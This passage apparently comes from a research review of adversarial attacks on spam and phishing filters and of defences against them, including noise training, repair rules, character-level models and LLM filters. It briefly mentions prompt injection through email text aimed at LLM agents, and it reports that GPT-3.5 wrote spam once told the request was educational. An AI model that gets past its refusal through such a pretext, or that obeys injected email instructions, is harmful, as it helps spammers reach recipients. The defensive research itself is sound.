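The class sizes in Hotoğlu and colleagues' tables show that the losses came from legitimate mail the filters mistook for spam, although they explain the losses as spam mistaken for legitimate mail. The clearest example is in Hotoğlu (2024), *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters*, the master's thesis that contains the SpamAssassin results. Legitimate messages outnumber spam there by about three to one, and the errors fall in the larger group. The attack had removed the words most typical of legitimate mail from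 those messages, and the filters flagged them. Almost all the spam still went to the junk folder, so the attack would not have helped a spammer.

Other ways of choosing the words did let spam through. With Replace-1 scores and unknown tokens, the dense network missed 48% of the Enron spam and the convolutional network missed 36%. Misspellings were less effective, and no character attack got more than 10.5% of the Enron spam past any filter. On SpamAssassin, though, inserted letters got 42% of the spam past the convolutional network.

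Word pieces gave uneven protection. When the program inserted letters into words chosen by spam probability, DistilBERT kept an accuracy of 88.2% on SpamAssassin, while the five whole-word filters fell to between 32% and 59%. On Enron mail, DistilBERT did worst of the six filters. Hotoğlu and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Enron messages are longer. The attacks on TREC mail did less damage, but they altered only 0.3% of the words.

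### Training on misspelled mail

None of those filters had trained on altered text. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad U P (2025) tested how much such training helps DistilBERT. The dataset contained about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. For one version of the detector, a program altered 30% of the training emails, inserting, deleting or substituting about a tenth of the characters in each. Many of the substitutes were look-alikes, such as "0" for "o".

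A second version trained on small changes to the embeddings, as the tokens' vectors are called. This technique, the Fast Gradient Method (FGM), calculates which direction of change would increase the model's error *L* fastest and moves the embeddings *e* a short distance that way:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_e L}{\lVert\nabla_e L\rVert_2},\qquad L_{\text{total}}=L(e)+\lambda\,L(e+\delta)$$

The step length ε was 0.01. The model then trained on the original and shifted embeddings together, with the shifted ones given half the weight (λ = 0.5). The table shows accuracy as the share of altered characters in the test emails rises.

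| Training | No noise (%) | 5% noise (%) | 10% noise (%) | 20% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 54.5 |
| Embedding changes (FGM) | 98.0 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| Character noise | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Both | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

At 20% noise, the ordinary detector did no better than labelling every email legitimate, which would have scored 60.7%. Training on character noise recovered most of the lost accuracy without meaningfully reducing accuracy on clean mail. The embedding changes helped much less because they happen after the tokenizer has split the text. They teach the model to tolerate vectors very close to that of "account", but a misspelling such as "acc0unt" makes the tokenizer produce different pieces, as "natuee" did for BERT, and the vectors of those pieces may be far from the original. At 20% noise, about 79% of seven-letter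 words contain at least one altered character, so the model has to work mainly from such pieces, and only training on misspelled text exposes it to them.

Combining the two methods added 1.6 points at 20% noise. That is about 45 of the roughly 2,800 test emails, from a single training run, so the benefit is plausible but small.

With 10% noise, the combined detector lost 1.1 points, about as little as CharGRU lost in its own test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the emails differ and Chiper and Ionescu altered only the phishing emails. Sajad U P apparently altered both classes, so the detector couldn't use garbled text as a sign of phishing. The DistilBERT result is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to classify emails despite noise. However, DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as CharGRU.

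The test noise was random and of the same kinds as the training noise. Adversarial training helped BERT very little when Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker search for the most damaging edit.

One of Sajad U P's examples suggests that the noise-trained model still misreads some disguised words. In a warning about "unauthorized actions linked to your account", the word "account" counted towards phishing, but "acc0unt" counted slightly against it. The model was still 98% confident that the altered email was phishing, because "your" and "unauthorized" were intact. It would have less evidence in a message with fewer telling words.

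### Is it the characters or the training?

Character-level models in these studies often have the advantages of both a different input and training on altered text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*. They classified articles from AG's News with an LSTM that received, for each word, either a whole-word vector or one that a small convolutional network had built from the word's letters. One set of altered articles came from an attack that used gradients to choose up to 30 edits, and the other used people's real misspellings from published lists.

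| Model | Unaltered (%) | Chosen edits (%) | Real misspellings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 92.2 | 53.4 | 82.5 |
| Words, after a spelling corrector | 92.1 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Characters | 92.0 | 71.0 | 87.9 |
| Characters, trained on misspellings | 91.9 | 84.4 | 89.4 |

When an attacker chose the edits, switching from word to character input added 17.6 points, and training on misspellings added another 13.4. Putting a spelling corrector in front of the word model did nearly as well as both changes together. The attack changed each word at most once, and a corrector can usually undo such misspellings. People's own mistakes are often further from the correct word, and on those the corrector added only two points, while character input alone added more than five.

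Liu and colleagues did not train the word model on misspellings, and it would probably have learned little from them because most would have become the same unknown token. DistilBERT could learn from Sajad U P's noise because word pieces keep some of the spelling. Training can therefore give a word-piece filter part of what character input provides, but a whole-word filter needs a repair step.

### Facebook's repair rules and word vectors

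*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at Facebook and New York University, challenges character-level models more directly. The researchers wanted to detect "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes and shares. They identified ten ways people disguise such posts and built a pipeline with two repair rules and a new kind of word vector.

One rule removes separators by joining runs of single letters, so "l i k e" becomes "like", and by deleting a symbol that fills every second place in a word, as in "l.i.k.e". This is more selective than the Tufts filter's character deletion. The other replaces look-alikes using Unicode's list of confusable characters and 38 combinations such as "/\\" for "A".

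The rules leave ordinary misspellings alone, because the correct word is often ambiguous. Bhalerao and colleagues found 26 dictionary words within one letter of "like". Their word vectors, Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V), instead place similar spellings close together. The program first chooses about 385 index words that differ widely from one another. It then describes any word *a* by its similarity to each index word *b*:

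$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\min(|a|,|b|)}{L(a,b)}$$

Here |*a*| is the length of a word and *L* is the number of letters inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one word into the other. Identical words score twice their length. If "niagara" is an index word, "viagra" is two edits away and scores 6/2 = 3, while "v1agra" is three edits away and scores 2. Against unrelated index words, the two spellings score nearly the same. A small network then turns the list of similarities into a vector by learning to predict neighbouring words, so the vector reflects meaning as well as spelling.

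The researchers compared these vectors with those of fastText, which averages vectors for a word's character n-grams. They measured how far a misspelling moved a word's vector, as a fraction of the usual distance between two random words. For words from Facebook posts, hitting a neighbouring key moved the vector by 0.015 with CW2V and 0.230 with fastText. Swapped letters moved it by 0.175 with CW2V and 0.351 with fastText, and repeated or missing vowels moved it by 0.045 with CW2V and 0.172 with fastText. Random spaces moved it further with CW2V (0.502) than with fastText (0.320), because CW2V depends on finding whole words.

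More stable vectors did not improve the classifier. The next table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random bait post above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the altered posts, a program had disguised every word of three or more letters.

| Vectors or model | Unaltered | Altered, no repair | Altered, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW2V | 0.704 (with the repair rules) | Not reported | 0.673 |
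| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| fastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| fastText, trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

The paper's summary contrasts CW2V's fall from 0.70 to 0.67 with a fall from 0.76 to 0.64 for a version of fastText, but only CW2V had the repair rules in that comparison. With the same rules, fastText fell by 0.04 and still scored well above CW2V. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledge that fastText performed best overall and think this is because it learns more parameters.

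So the challenge to character-level models holds for the stability of the vectors but not for classification. The repair rules produced the study's strongest result, raising fastText's score on altered posts by 0.116. Adding altered posts to its training data raised the score by only 0.014 without the rules and not at all with them. The rules also need no retraining, though someone has to extend them whenever senders invent a new separator or look-alike character.

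### Large language models as filters

Large language models are trained on text that contains many misspellings, so they might handle altered text without special training or repair. *JEV vs. LLMs* (November 2026) compared phishing filters and found that a system called Jev was 79.7% accurate, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra 78.9%, a Gemini model 76.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 72.8%. All four caught at least 92% of the phishing, but between 29% and 35% of the emails they flagged were legitimate. Jev's figures imply that it flagged about 38% of all legitimate emails. The study therefore recommends using such systems to sort suspicious messages, with safeguards before any automatic blocking.

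Other tests give very different false positive rates. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of legitimate English emails, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok-3 24.1%. For Bangla emails, the rates rose to 30.6% for Claude and 44.1% for Grok. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. That would be too few phishing emails to measure recall reliably, but Claude's increase from about four false alarms to 52 is too large to be chance.

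How well a language model catches phishing also depends on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents built on language models could miss more than 97% of phishing under the worst instructions tested. People fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which the email contains instructions to the model. A character-level network isn't open to this attack because it doesn't follow instructions.

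None of these scores measures resistance to disguised spelling. The closest evidence is the Chinese spam test in *ReCAST*, where the most accurate model was too expensive to run on every message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) quotes a price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, so reading a million 500-token emails would cost about $5,000. Cheaper models would reduce the bill, but a provider would still have good reason to send only doubtful messages to a language model. Language models are also slow, as the comparison between Llama 3.2 and CharGRU showed.

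### Harmless sentences and fluent phishing

A spammer can also leave the spelling alone and add innocent text. Hotoğlu and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence typical of legitimate mail to each spam message and a spam-like sentence to each legitimate one. (When they added only one kind of sentence, the errors mostly appeared in the class they had not altered, so the labels of those tests may be the wrong way round. The test with both avoids the problem.) Before the attack, no filter missed more than 4% of the spam. Afterwards they missed these shares:

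| Filter | Enron (%) | SpamAssassin (%) | TREC 2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| LSTM with attention | 16.0 | 2.1 | 38.2 |
| Convolutional | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.5 |
| Dense | 59.3 | 13.2 | 65.7 |
| Transformer | 84.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| DistilBERT | Unclear | 5.2 | 0.1 |

On Enron mail, one added sentence got far more spam past most of these filters than any misspelling did. (DistilBERT's Enron result is an exact copy of a row for the dense network.) No filter with results for all three collections was resistant on every one, and the table gives no evidence that a different input would help. Appended words were also the most damaging attack on the character-level detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested.

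Phishing emails written by a language model don't need to be disguised. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) cites Eze and Shamir's finding that these emails are longer and more grammatically regular than earlier ones written by people. They are also cheap, at $0.002 to $0.004 for an email tailored to one person, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*.

Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones. The model refused to write spam until they said the request was for educational purposes. Filters trained on Enron mail did very badly on these emails. The five whole-word filters each caught between 5.6% and 7.6% of the spam. DistilBERT caught 98% but also flagged 280 of the 500 legitimate emails.

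Subtle writing can't explain the results, because the published examples include a half-price sale with a free iPhone and a prize holiday in the Maldives. All five whole-word filters flagged a larger share of the legitimate emails than of the spam, which is worse than guessing. The filters may have learned the topics that Enron's staff and the spammers of that period wrote about, which would be little use on invented emails from 2024. An error in the labels could produce the same pattern, and because each class has 500 emails, the totals can't rule it out.

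Other detectors have performed much better on machine-written phishing. Eskandarian and colleagues describe one that was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail but still had an F1 score of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by language models. Another, built to detect such emails, identified 98.96% of them. However well the email is written, the sender still has to ask for a password, a payment or a click, and a filter can learn to recognise that request.
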